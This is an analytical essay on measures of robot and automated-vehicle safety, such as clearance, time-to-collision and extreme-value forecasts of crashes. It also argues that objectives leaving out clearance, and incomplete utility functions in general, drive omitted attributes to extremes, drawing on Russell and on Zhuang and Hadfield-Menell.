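
The same framework yields a danger score, the safety potential, which combines two differences. Each is the time one road user needs to stop minus the time until the two are predicted to collide. If the collision is 2 seconds away and the two need 3 and 2.5 seconds to stop, the differences are 1 and 0.5 seconds. Criticality Metrics' *Safety Potential (SP)*, an entry in an online catalogue of such measures, notes that no empirical analysis of the score's validity is available. A proof that obedient road users never collide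 doesn't establish how often a high score precedes a crash on a road where some disobey.

*Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric for Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* (Weng, Rao and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each nearby road user, instead of cooperating, does everything it can to hit the car while the car does everything it can to escape. The software predicts their motion in small time steps, and the first step at which the car can't keep far enough away gives a worst-case time-to-collision. Only one road user is treated as hostile at a time, because otherwise a car in traffic would almost never count as safe.

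But the worst-case calculation considers only the movements that its model of the other party allows. The model pedestrian can reach 3 m/s instantly but can turn by at most 0.3 radians per second, so a quarter turn takes more than five seconds, while a real person can do it in one. The calculation would therefore underestimate the danger from a child who is walking along the kerb and suddenly turns into the road.

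### Repeated and prolonged approaches

All these measures describe one moment or one encounter. A robot that brushes past ten chairs has had more opportunities to hit something than one that brushes past a single chair, even if their minimum clearances are equal. Nair and Kobilarov, in *Collision Avoidance Norms In Trajectory Planning*, looked for a single number that takes this into account. They turn the distance $d(t)$ to the nearest obstacle into a risk:

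$$f(t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{d(t)}-\dfrac{1}{d_0} & \text{if } d(t)<d_0\\[1.5ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $d_0$ is a distance that poses no danger. They then compare four ways of summarising $f$ over a whole path. The $L^1$ norm is the area under the risk curve, and the $L^2$ norm is the square root of the area under its square. The $L^\infty$ norm is the curve's peak, which ranks paths exactly as minimum clearance does. The $H^1$ norm also counts how fast the risk changes:

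$$\lVert f\rVert_{H^1}=\left(\int f(t)^2+f'(t)^2\,dt\right)^{1/2}$$

They tried these on four invented risk curves and got the following values, which are comparable only within a column:

| Path | $L^1$ | $L^2$ | $L^\infty$ | $H^1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one approach | 10.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| B: two approaches like A's | 20.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 8.4 |
| C: one approach with twice the peak risk, two minor ones | 11.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 17.5 |
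| D: like C, but with more serious minor approaches | 10.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 37.8 |

Nair and Kobilarov think most people would rank A as safest, then B, C and D. Only $H^1$ produces that order. $L^\infty$ can't distinguish one approach from two, and $L^1$ gives A and D the same score.

Agreement with intuition on four invented curves is weak evidence, so the researchers also simulated a small helicopter flying over rough terrain by five routes. They estimated the collision risk at each moment by drawing a sphere around the helicopter, as wide as its possible position error, and calculating what share of the sphere lay inside the terrain. $H^1$ was the only distance-based norm that picked the safest route, but it did so narrowly (0.37 to 0.38). It also put the third and fourth routes in the wrong order, so no distance-based norm ranked all five correctly.

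Another weakness of the $H^1$ norm is that its value depends on the unit of time, because it adds a risk to a rate of change. The published values imply that measuring time in units half as long would reverse the order of the two safest routes. A robot also raises its score as much by backing quickly away from a wall as by rushing towards it.

### Distances from people

With people, the question is also how much distance is enough. Liu and colleagues, in their 2026 assessment of automated vehicles, sort the sideways distance between a pedestrian and the car's path into five zones:

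| Zone | Distance | Basis for the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | under 0.9 m | Three-foot passing laws, common in the United States |
| Assertive | 0.9–1.5 m | Germany's minimum for overtaking in built-up areas |
| Normal | 1.5–2.0 m | Top of the range of average clearances (0.9–2.0 m) observed when drivers overtake pedestrians |
| Conservative | 2.0–3.0 m | Apparently the researchers' own judgement |
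| Ultra-conservative | over 3.0 m | No upper limit |

The zones are therefore based on law and custom, not on crash data. The rules and observations behind them also concern overtaking, whereas in the tests a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. The limits don't change with speed either. Passing 1.6 metres from somebody is "normal" at 5 m/s, the car's usual speed in these tests, and would still be "normal" at 30 m/s. The assessment partly makes up for this by also measuring time-to-collision, the distance ahead and post-encroachment time, and classifying each run by its worst result.

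Distance also can't show who prevented a collision. If a robot drives straight at a pedestrian and she jumps aside, the minimum clearance may be the same as if the robot had gone around her. Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, cite studies in which people did much of the work of avoiding collisions with robots in public places. A robot may therefore have a good clearance record in large part because people moved out of its way.

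Their proposed index starts by projecting both parties forward at constant velocity and finding how close their centres would come. From this predicted distance $D$ they calculate a conflict potential:

$$CP=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{D}{r_1+r_2}\right)$$

Each party is a circle, with a radius of half a metre in the simulations. If the centres are on course to meet exactly, the potential is 1. If they would pass 30 centimetres apart, it is 0.7. Encounters further in the future count for less, and those more than 12 seconds away don't count. The software then recalculates the conflict as if one party had kept its previous velocity. The difference shows how much that party's change of course or speed helped.

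In a simulated head-on encounter between a pedestrian and a robot, whichever one reacts alone gets 100% of the responsibility for avoiding the collision. If both follow the same avoidance rule, each gets 50%. These percentages alone don't show who is to blame. A slower pedestrian who has to leap out of the way of a robot coming up behind her gets 100%, the same as if she had politely stepped aside for a robot she could see. Probst and colleagues call the robot's behaviour in the first case completely unacceptable. The index also can't replace clearance, because the conflict potential is zero whenever the circles are on course to miss each other, whether by a centimetre or by ten metres.

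### From near misses to crashes

A small clearance or a short time-to-collision matters for safety mainly if it makes a crash more likely. The simplest way to estimate crashes from near misses is to assume a fixed ratio, such as one crash for every 10,000 near misses. Songchitruksa, in *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, objects that this traditional approach treats the risk as constant across locations. If two junctions have the same number of near misses, but vehicles miss by a metre at one and by ten centimetres at the other, a fixed ratio will misleadingly predict the same number of crashes at both. He also points out that human observers often decide what counts as a near miss, and their judgements are subjective.

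His alternative is extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating the probability of events more extreme than any in the data. Hydrologists use it with a few decades of measurements to estimate how high a flood might rise in a century. In traffic, the data are near misses and the more extreme event is a crash.

One of the two main ways researchers use extreme value theory is the block maxima method, which divides the record into blocks, such as hours, and keeps only the most dangerous moment in each. A list of minimum clearances from separate runs is already in this form, with one run per block. The expected minimum clearance uses only the average of that list, while extreme value theory uses the distribution of its smallest values.

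The peak-over-threshold method keeps every encounter closer than some threshold $u$. Let $p_u$ be the share of encounters below the threshold. If the amounts by which they fall short of it follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which the theory justifies for a sufficiently extreme threshold, then

$$P(\text{contact})=p_u\left(1+\frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale of the shortfalls and $\xi$ sets the shape of the tail. If $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $p_u\,e^{-u/\sigma}$. If $\xi$ is negative, the tail has an end, and the probability of contact is zero if the tail ends before contact.

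Suppose a robot passes people 10,000 times without touching anyone and comes within 50 centimetres in 200 of those passes. Let $\sigma$ be 10 centimetres. The forecast then depends heavily on $\xi$:

| $\xi$ | Expected contacts per 10,000 passes |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 6.3 |

With 200 close passes, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.07. If an analyst's best estimate is zero, they can't rule out −0.1 or 0.1, and the forecasts for those two values differ by a factor of about 18. The forecast is still far more informative than a count of zero collisions, but it may be wrong by an order of magnitude.

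Orsini's doctoral thesis fits one model to the negative of time-to-collision and another to a shifted version of its reciprocal. The two scales stretch the data differently near the moment of contact, so the same near misses can yield different forecasts.

Researchers validate such a forecast by comparing it with recorded crashes. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* relates post-encroachment times from 4,189 lane changes to lane-change crashes, using both the block maxima and peak-over-threshold methods. Several comparisons of the two have favoured peak-over-threshold. Block maxima discards a lot of data, since an hour with five near misses contributes only one.

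How closely near misses track crashes is less settled. Orsini, who used a year of radar data from 19 points along a 150-kilometre Italian motorway, lists the probabilistic relationship between the two among the field's open questions. A good match at one site is weak evidence for a forecasting method. If a junction has had four crashes in several years, the 95% confidence interval for its expected number runs from about 1 to 10, so forecasts of two and nine crashes would both be consistent with the record. A convincing validation needs many sites and should check whether those with the highest forecasts have the most crashes.

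Liu and colleagues built a simulation of human traffic that produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records from 2016 to 2021. They designed it to reproduce real statistics on dangerous events, so the match is more a check on how well they built it than an independent prediction. The match also concerns human drivers, so it doesn't show that a given time-to-collision is equally dangerous for an automated car.

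Developers nonetheless use these measures to decide what counts as safe. In *AgentDrive*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) generated 300,000 driving scenarios with a language model and simulated them. They computed measures such as minimum time-to-collision and headway, then used fixed rules to label the results "unsafe", "inefficient" or one of two kinds of "safe". A model trained on those labels learns to overlook the dangers that the measures miss.

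### Whether near misses and crashes share causes

Extrapolating from near misses to crashes means treating a crash as a near miss with less clearance, but critics object that the two may have different causes. A robot might pass close to people on purpose, in full control, and collide only when it fails to detect someone. Suppose it makes 200 deliberate close passes, all at 20 centimetres or more, but hits a person it hasn't detected once in every 10,000 passes. A model fitted to the deliberate passes could put the minimum clearance at 20 centimetres and forecast no collisions.

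Researchers who use extreme value theory reply that they extrapolate only from the most serious close passes, which are rarer than ordinary ones but have more in common with crashes. They can also match each kind of near miss to its own kind of crash, as the freeway study does with lane changes. This helps, but a stricter threshold leaves less data. If the robot's owners keep only the 20 closest passes instead of 200, the standard error of $\xi$ rises from 0.07 to 0.22. A stricter threshold also can't account for a cause that has produced no near misses.

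In tests of Autoware.Universe, an oncoming car drifted towards the system's lane in 153 runs, and the system never steered aside. It collided with the car in 109 runs, and in 20 others the two passed alongside each other without touching. The failure was the same every time, and the outcome depended on the other car's position and speed. In a case like this, someone who had seen only the 20 passes could have concluded that a collision was likely.

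In the left-turn test, by contrast, another car turned across the system's path. The system collided in 56% of runs, but none of the other runs fell into the aggressive zone, and most were conservative or ultra-conservative. When the system avoided the other car, it usually left plenty of room, so near misses would have given little warning of the collisions. In a third test, where a car from the next lane moved into the system's lane, half the runs were aggressive and none ended in a collision.

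The widest gap was between two pedestrian tests in which Liu and colleagues used the same usual speed and the same boundaries for difficulty. At marked crossings, the system had no collisions in 150 runs and always stayed at least 4.48 metres short of the pedestrian. When a pedestrian walking along the roadside suddenly crossed where there was no marked crossing, the car hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs. An engineer who had tested only the marked crossings would have recorded excellent clearances and, by post-encroachment time, six near misses. In those six runs the car entered the crossing less than a second after the pedestrian had left its path, so a forecast based on them would probably have missed the danger to a pedestrian who suddenly steps out in front of the car.

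## Why an objective without clearance leads the agent close to obstacles

Clearance is an imperfect measure of danger, but an agent gives it up if its objective doesn't reward it. An invented example shows how much the agent gains by doing so. A robot has to travel 10 metres to its goal, and a round pillar is centred halfway along the straight line there. The pillar has a radius of 70 centimetres and the robot a radius of 30, so their centres must stay at least 1 metre apart to avoid contact.

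The shortest path that stays at least $R$ metres from the pillar's centre has three parts. The robot drives straight until it meets a circle of radius $R$ around the pillar, follows the circle for a while, then drives straight to the goal. The total length is

$$L(R)=2\sqrt{25-R^2}+2R\arcsin\frac{R}{5}$$

and the clearance is $R-1$.

| Clearance | Path length | Extra path compared with touching | Price of further clearance (metres of path per metre) |
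|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 10.20 m | 0 cm | 0.40 |
| 0.25 m | 10.31 m | 11 cm | 0.51 |
| 0.5 m | 10.45 m | 25 cm | 0.61 |
| 1 m | 10.81 m | 61 cm | 0.82 |

Keeping half a metre away from the pillar makes the path 25 centimetres longer, which adds a quarter of a second at 1 m/s. Most people would think the clearance worth the delay. But a collision-only objective doesn't reward clearance, so the best path has none and runs along the pillar's surface for 40 centimetres.

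The last column of the table is the slope of the length formula, $2\arcsin(R/5)$, which is also the angle in radians through which the path turns. At the pillar's surface this is 0.40 radians, or 23 degrees, so the first centimetre of clearance adds 4 millimetres to the path. The same rule holds at the corner of a building, where each metre of clearance adds about 1.57 metres to a path that turns 90 degrees, roughly four times as much as at the pillar. Clearance therefore adds the most length at sharp corners, where a robot is also least able to see who is coming.

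Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, makes the same argument about reinforcement learning. If every step reduces the reward, the best policy under a collision-only reward should take the agent right up to the obstacle's surface. Simulated robot arms trained on such a reward passed close to obstacles. Hao adds that the best policy goes through the obstacle wherever that loses less reward than going round, which is possible in a simulator that lets objects overlap. In the pillar example, driving straight through saves 20 centimetres, so the best policy would do so whenever the penalty for contact was smaller than the penalty for travelling those 20 centimetres.

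An agent with a collision-only objective can still pass an obstacle without touching it. If the pillar's centre stood 1.3 metres to one side of the straight line, the robot would pass it with 30 centimetres to spare, because the pillar wasn't in the way. Bending the path slightly would increase that gap to 40 centimetres and make the path 2 millimetres longer. An optimiser with a collision-only objective and a perfect model of the robot's movements would still choose the straight line, because it is shorter and the extra clearance adds nothing to the robot's utility.

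### Shortest paths bend at corners

The pillar example is a special case of a general fact about shortest paths. The textbook chapter *Visibility Graphs* proves that any shortest path among obstacles with straight edges consists of straight segments and can bend only at the obstacles' corners.

The shortest path can bend only at the corners of obstacles. If a path bends in open space, we can draw a small circle around the bend that contains no obstacle and replace the part of the path inside the circle with a straight line. The new path is shorter, so the old one wasn't the shortest. The same argument rules out a bend partway along an obstacle's edge, because half of the circle is still free and the straight line fits inside that half. The chapter compares the shortest path to a rubber band stretched from start to goal, which contracts until the obstacles stop it.

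So if a shortest path has to bend, its minimum clearance is zero. A robot that mustn't touch anything has no shortest path in such a case, because it can always shorten its route by moving a little closer to the obstacle. *Shortest-Path Roadmaps* (LaValle, 2020) describes the usual solution, which is to let the path touch the obstacles in the calculation and then move it outwards very slightly. Forbidding contact therefore creates almost no safety margin, because the robot can avoid contact with as little extra path length as one likes. In the pillar example, a clearance of 1 millimetre adds 0.4 millimetres to the path.

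Researchers in computational geometry have long treated this as a drawback. Agarwal, Fox and Salzman (2017), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Computing High-Quality Paths amid Polygonal Obstacles*, give it as a reason for seeking paths that are both short and clear of obstacles. Al-Jumaily and Leung, in *Wavefront Propagation and Fuzzy Based Autonomous Navigation*, encountered the same problem on a real robot. They planned routes for a small indoor robot by dividing its map into cells, numbering each cell by its distance from a source and moving from each cell to a lower-numbered one. The routes passed extremely close to walls and corners. When they allowed only a small safety distance, the robot's separate obstacle-avoidance software kept treating the wall as a hazard and interrupting the journey.

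Some objectives reward speed instead of short paths. *Visibility Graphs* mentions robots that have to stop and rotate to change direction, so a longer path with fewer turns may be quicker for them. Such a robot might pass a corner at a distance if that saved it a turn. But this clearance would be a side effect, and a change to the motors or the floor plan could remove it.

### The case for leaving clearance out

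The strongest objection to this argument is that the robot in the example steers perfectly. Real robots drift, so one that plans a path that just touches a pillar will hit it about half the time. If the objective penalises collisions heavily enough and the robot's model includes this drift, the robot should keep a safety margin without any clearance term.

The pillar example can be extended to test this. Suppose the robot's sideways error as it passes the pillar is normally distributed with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 centimetres, and that the robot draws one such error per pass. Let a collision cost as much as $K$ metres of extra path. If the robot plans a clearance of $m$, it collides when the error towards the pillar exceeds $m$, and its expected cost is

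$$L(1+m)+K\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term rises with $m$ and the second falls. The cost is lowest when one more centimetre of clearance adds as much path as it saves in expected collisions. If $\lambda$ is the price of clearance, this gives

$$m=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{K}{\lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}}$$

With $\lambda$ held at 0.40, the best margins are as follows. (The price actually rises with distance, which would make each margin about a centimetre smaller.)

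| Cost of a collision | Best margin | Chance of collision per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m of path | 0.30 m | 1 in 830 |
| 100 m | 0.37 m | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1,000 m | 0.43 m | 1 in 110,000 |
| 10,000 m | 0.48 m | 1 in 1.25 million |

The robot now keeps a sensible distance from obstacles, even though the objective contains only path length and collisions. Each tenfold increase in the collision penalty adds 5 to 7 centimetres to this distance. The distance depends far more on the size of the error, $\sigma$, and is nearly proportional to it.

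Many planners take a similar approach, but usually limit the probability of collision instead of assigning a penalty to it. *Chance Constraints Integrated MPC Navigation in Uncertainty amongst Dynamic Obstacles* (2018) expresses this limit for drones as a minimum number of standard deviations by which the drone should deviate from its path. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the robot in the example would need 3.1 standard deviations, or 31 centimetres.

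Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, consider a robot that is unsure where the obstacles are. They surround each obstacle with a "shadow", a region that contains the whole obstacle with at least a chosen probability. If the robot's path stays out of every shadow, its chance of hitting anything is at most the sum, over all obstacles, of the chance that the obstacle extends outside its shadow. In one of their examples, this certifies that a path's collision probability is below 0.26%. An obstacle far from the path can have a very large shadow, so it adds almost nothing to the sum.

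They also point out that a robot can meet a risk limit on average while exceeding it on half of its journeys. If the limit is 1%, for example, the robot could toss a coin and take a path with a 1.5% risk on heads and one with a 0.5% risk on tails. They therefore require the limit to hold whatever the robot observes along the way. A robot that minimises expected cost has no such restriction, and will take an unusually risky path whenever the safer detour is long enough.

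### Margins in human behaviour

People also keep margins that nobody rewards directly. Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy asked volunteers to touch a green circle on a screen under time pressure. Each hit earned 100 points, but volunteers lost 100 or 500 points if they touched a red circle that was beside the green one or partly overlapped it. Although the scoring didn't reward distance from the red circle, the volunteers aimed farther from it. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* (Zhang, Daw and Maloney, 2013) reports that they scored between 92% and 107% of what the best possible aim was predicted to score. *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty* describes a similar experiment in which volunteers aimed away from the red circle when touching it carried a penalty.

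Driving may work the same way. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, built a simulated driver without a rule about distance. For each point on a map of the road, the model multiplies the driver's belief that the car might be there in the next few seconds by how bad it would be to be there, then adds up the results. The simulated driver tries to reach its preferred speed while keeping this total below a threshold. It moved away from parked cars, slowed down when there were cars on both sides, and drove faster in wider lanes.

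These results matched the trends in published studies of human drivers across seven kinds of situation. This is decent evidence that risk can explain much of the distance drivers keep. However, the parameters came from one 25-year-old volunteer in a driving simulator, and matching a trend is easier than matching exact distances. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* reports a similar finding for two cars merging. The simulated drivers left gaps that depended on their speed, although nobody had programmed them to.

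An agent whose utility function leaves out clearance won't necessarily pass dangerously close to obstacles. Whether it does depends on how accurately it estimates its own errors, how heavily its utility function penalizes collisions, and whether passing close does any harm without contact.

### When the agent underestimates its errors

Suppose the robot's software assumes a sideways error of 5 centimetres, but the true figure is still 10. With a collision cost of 1,000 metres, the robot chooses a margin of 22 centimetres instead of the 43 it would choose using the true error. It calculates that it will collide once in 230,000 passes, but it actually collides about once in 77, nearly 1,500 times as often as it would with the 43-centimetre margin.

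Raising the penalty hardly helps:

| Cost of a collision | Margin if it assumes 5 cm | Actual chance of collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m of path | 0.16 m | 5.2% |
| 100 m | 0.19 m | 2.6% |
| 1,000 m | 0.22 m | 1.3% |
| 10,000 m | 0.25 m | 0.7% |

To make this robot keep the 43 centimetres of clearance it needs, a designer would have to set the collision penalty at about 500 trillion metres of path, more than 3,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Even enormous penalties have little effect because the software multiplies them by its estimate of the collision probability, which is almost zero.

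Overestimating the error does much less harm than underestimating it. A robot that assumes an error of 20 centimetres drives about a quarter of a metre further than it needs to. The robot that assumes 5 centimetres saves about 10 centimetres of path per pass, but its expected collisions are as bad as 13 metres of extra path. A designer who isn't sure of the error should therefore assume a large one. A fixed minimum clearance has much the same effect, and it doesn't shrink when somebody updates the error model with figures from an unusually smooth floor.

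Getting the standard deviation right isn't enough either. Suppose the robot's error has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in 99% of passes, but 50 centimetres in the other 1%, when a wheel slips. An engineer would measure an overall standard deviation of 11 centimetres, which looks trivially different from 10. But at a margin of 43 centimetres, the slips raise the collision rate from one in 110,000 passes to about one in 510, and they account for almost all of the collisions.

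A limit on collision probability, like a penalty for collisions, depends on an estimate of that probability. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) states that if a prediction model supplies the probabilities, the guarantee applies to the model's estimate of them. *Chance-Constrained Motion Planning using Modeled Distance-to-Collision Functions* (2021) notes that earlier planners checked the limit at separate points along a path without guaranteeing the path as a whole. A limit of 1 in 1,000 at each of 100 points would allow a collision in almost 10% of runs if the errors at those points were independent.

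People don't know their own errors very well, even though they choose good margins. Zhang and colleagues trained 18 volunteers to hit targets on a screen, then asked them which of two shapes would be easier to hit. The volunteers' errors were typically about 1.4 times as large vertically as horizontally. Ten volunteers chose as if they knew roughly how much their touches scattered, but most of the ten assumed that the scatter was the same in every direction. The other eight seemed to compare the areas of the shapes, as if they thought their scatter was far larger than it was. A robot that overestimated its errors in this way would be too cautious.

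People with such inaccurate beliefs can still do well in the red-circle task because its penalties are mild. Zhang and colleagues calculated that someone who wrongly believed their touches were spread evenly over a disc would still earn 97% of the maximum. The penalties are at most five times the reward, so the best aim depends mainly on ordinary errors, which people see all the time. If the penalty were a thousand times larger, the best aim would depend on errors that someone might make once in a lifetime. Good performance under mild penalties is therefore poor evidence that an agent will keep the right distance when a mistake could kill someone.

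### When collisions are too cheap

A collision penalty of 1,000 metres means that the robot would hit the pillar to avoid driving more than an extra kilometre. Few people would accept that if the pillar were a child. If people would have the robot drive up to 1,000 metres further to avoid a collision, but the designer sets the penalty at 10 metres, the margin falls only from 43 to 30 centimetres, while collisions become about 136 times as frequent.

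Published rewards can be even less demanding. A reward in *TASC*, for example, penalises lateness as heavily as hitting a pedestrian. In Hao's simulation, a robot arm loses 0.2 points for every step it spends inside a pillar. At every step, wherever it is, the arm also loses 0.05 points plus one point for each metre between it and the goal. At 20 centimetres from the goal, it therefore loses 0.25 points for an extra step, which is more than the penalty for being inside a pillar.

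Designers may have reasons for keeping the collision penalty small. Hao suggests that a very large penalty could outweigh the reward for reaching the goal, so that a learning agent never finds out how to do its job. In that case, the penalty reflects what made the training work and shouldn't be read as an estimate of the harm.

An outside observer can't easily tell whether a robot sets a low penalty for collisions or underestimates its own error. A robot that keeps 22 centimetres from the pillar may set the penalty at 1,000 metres and underestimate its error by half, or it may know its error exactly and set the penalty at only 1.2 metres. The same problem arises with people. *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood* found that children up to the age of 11 aimed too close to the penalty circle to earn the most points. We can't tell from their aim alone whether they misjudged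 their accuracy or cared less about the penalty. The two faults need different remedies, because better error estimates wouldn't help a robot whose collision penalty is wrong.

### When closeness does harm by itself

Suppose the robot has the right collision penalty and a perfect model of its errors, and its makers improve the steering until the sideways error is only 1 centimetre. With a penalty of 1,000 metres per collision, the best margin falls from 43 centimetres to 5, and the chance of a collision drops to about 1 in 1.25 million. The robot does better on its objective because it takes a shorter path and hits fewer things, but it now passes 5 centimetres from the obstacle, even if the obstacle is a person.

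Skilled people also leave little clearance. *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk* gives the example of a footballer taking a penalty. An experienced player can aim close to the goalpost because the ball usually goes where they want, while a less accurate player should aim further inside. A ball passing close to a goalpost bothers no one, but a pedestrian may mind very much how close a robot comes.

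She doesn't know that the robot's error is 1 centimetre. How safe she feels depends on her own estimate of the risk, but a collision-only objective includes only the robot's estimate. She may flinch, or step into the road to get away. Like the delivery robot passing the child, this robot allows for such movements only if it predicts that they could cause a collision, so frightening her without contact doesn't lower its utility. Its utility also doesn't fall if it leaves her no room to step forward and she has to stand still until it has gone.

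A designer could correct the risk-only objective by penalising fright and inconvenience like any other harm. Because both depend on how close the robot comes, the objective would then penalise small distances even when the chance of contact was zero, which would in effect add a clearance term.

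## When leaving an attribute out of a utility function does harm

A robot that gives up its clearance for a shorter path is one example of a wider problem. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described it in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), part of an online debate about the dangers of AI. He wrote that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, the optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for instead of what he wanted.

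Russell wrote "often" and "may" because an optimiser can leave an omitted attribute alone or push it to an extreme that bothers nobody.

### A model of omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world as a list of attributes $s_1,\dots,s_L$, each scored so that people want more of it. Their model also has:

- a lower bound $b_i$ for each attribute, below which it cannot fall;
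- a continuous cost $C(s)$ that rises with every attribute, where a state is feasible only if $C(s)\le 0$;
- the intended utility $U(s)$, which is continuous and also rises with every attribute;
- a continuous stated objective, which rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

Increasing any attribute uses up more of one limited resource, such as time or money, which leaves less for the others. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the resource is the attention of people using a website that recommends content. The four attributes are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The intended utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best feasible state has 5 of each, for an intended utility of 20. But well-being is hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement.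 If no attribute can fall below zero, the optimiser ends with about 7.1 of each rewarded attribute and none of the other two, which lowers the intended utility to about 14.1.

The first theorem generalises this. If optimisation converges to a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound.

To see why, suppose the agent settles on a state $s^*$ in which an omitted attribute $k$ is still above its bound. Lowering $k$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ doesn't affect the stated objective, but it frees some of the resource. The agent can spend that on raising an included attribute $j$ by a small amount $\delta$:

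$$s'=s^*-\varepsilon\,e_k+\delta\,e_j$$

Here $e_k$ and $e_j$ stand for one unit of each attribute. The new state is feasible and scores higher than $s^*$, so $s^*$ wasn't the optimum.

The proof depends on the cost rising with every attribute, and in the website example this holds only when the attributes are above zero. The square of a negative number grows as the number falls, so pushing diversity below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it. The optimiser would therefore leave diversity at zero even if it could fall to −10.

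### Clearance and speed

The pillar example fits the model. Suppose the robot drives at 1 m/s and has 11 seconds to reach its goal. Let $p$ be the number of seconds it saves and $m$ its clearance in metres. With the path length $L$ from that example, the cost is

$$C(p,m)=p+L(1+m)-11$$

This rises with both attributes, since more clearance makes the path longer, which takes more time. The stated objective rewards only $p$. If the robot mustn't overlap the pillar, the lower bound on clearance is zero, and the theorem correctly predicts that the robot will run along the pillar's surface. If nothing forbids contact, the lower bound is −1 metre, and the robot drives through the pillar's centre.

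This can happen even if the intended utility stops rising with clearance, as when nobody wants a second kilometre of it. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the proof uses only the stated objective and the cost.

Other assumptions are less likely to hold. If the pillar stands well to one side of the route, the cost doesn't rise with clearance, so the theorem doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to a robot that allows for its own steering errors, because reducing its clearance would raise its expected penalty for collisions.

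The model also assumes that the agent alone determines the final state. But a pedestrian can step back from a robot that comes too close, which keeps her clearance above zero even though the robot did nothing to preserve it. Neth notes that the agent's lack of control might prevent omitted attributes from reaching their minimum, but thinks it unwise to rely on this.

The theorem applies only to the state that optimisation converges to. Real software often stops optimising well before it converges, and the theorem gives no estimate of how far clearance will have fallen when it stops.

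### Compactness

An attribute at its lower bound isn't necessarily a problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". For example, when a warehouse robot brushes against an empty cardboard box, its clearance falls to zero, but nobody wanted it to keep clear of the box.

Their second theorem gives a condition for harm. Choose any level of utility $u$, however low, and consider all the states that are at least that good and that the cost allows:

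$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and }\ U(s)\ge u\}$$

Suppose this set is compact for every $u$, meaning that it includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. Then for any $u$, any incomplete objective and any attribute it omits, there is a threshold such that if the attribute's lower bound is below it, full optimisation brings utility down to $u$ or lower. The converse is also true, so compactness is exactly the condition under which fully optimising any incomplete objective can reduce utility arbitrarily far, provided the omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough.

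The reasoning resembles the first proof. If the set is compact, one of its states scores highest on the stated objective. From that state, the agent can lower the omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resource to raise its score. The new score is higher than that of any state in the set, so an agent that keeps optimising must eventually leave the set. The omitted attribute's lower bound has to be low enough to allow this decrease.

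Neth objects that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. His example has two attributes, $x$ and $y$, which might be happiness and beauty. Neither can fall below zero, the intended utility is $x+y$, and the constraint is

$$2^x+2^y\le 20$$

The best feasible state has both attributes at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Now suppose the stated objective rewards only $x$, and the world starts at (3, 3). An optimiser might first spend the unused resource and then cut $y$ step by step:

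| Step | $x$ | $y$ | Intended utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spend what is unused on $x$ | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Cut $y$ to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Cut $y$ to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Cut $y$ to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Things improve at first, so a short trial would make the objective look good. Giving up the last unit of $y$ adds less than 0.08 to $x$, but the optimiser does it anyway because its utility function gives $y$ no value. The robot at the pillar likewise gives up its last centimetre of clearance, although keeping it would lengthen the path very little.

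If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, the same optimiser ends at the same place, but utility rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak to determine whether people end up worse off than they started. They gain from (2, 2) only because $y$ can't fall below zero. If $y$ could fall to −1, optimisation would end with a total of 3.29, and they would lose from either start.

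Compactness is also too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit. Neth replaces $x+y$ with

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+y)}}$$

which lies between 0 and 1 and ranks every state exactly as before. The optimiser still moves from (3, 3) to a state that people like less. But now every state has a utility above zero. At $u=0$, the set therefore contains everything the cost allows, including states with $x$ or $y$ as far below zero as one likes, because the definition of compactness ignores the lower bounds. The set isn't compact, so the second theorem no longer guarantees harm. Anyone who thinks there is a limit to how badly a delivery can go has a utility function of this kind.

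### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions. One, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible state that maximises the intended utility has at least one omitted attribute above its lower bound. Full optimisation drives every omitted attribute to its lower bound, so it misses the best outcome when this condition holds.

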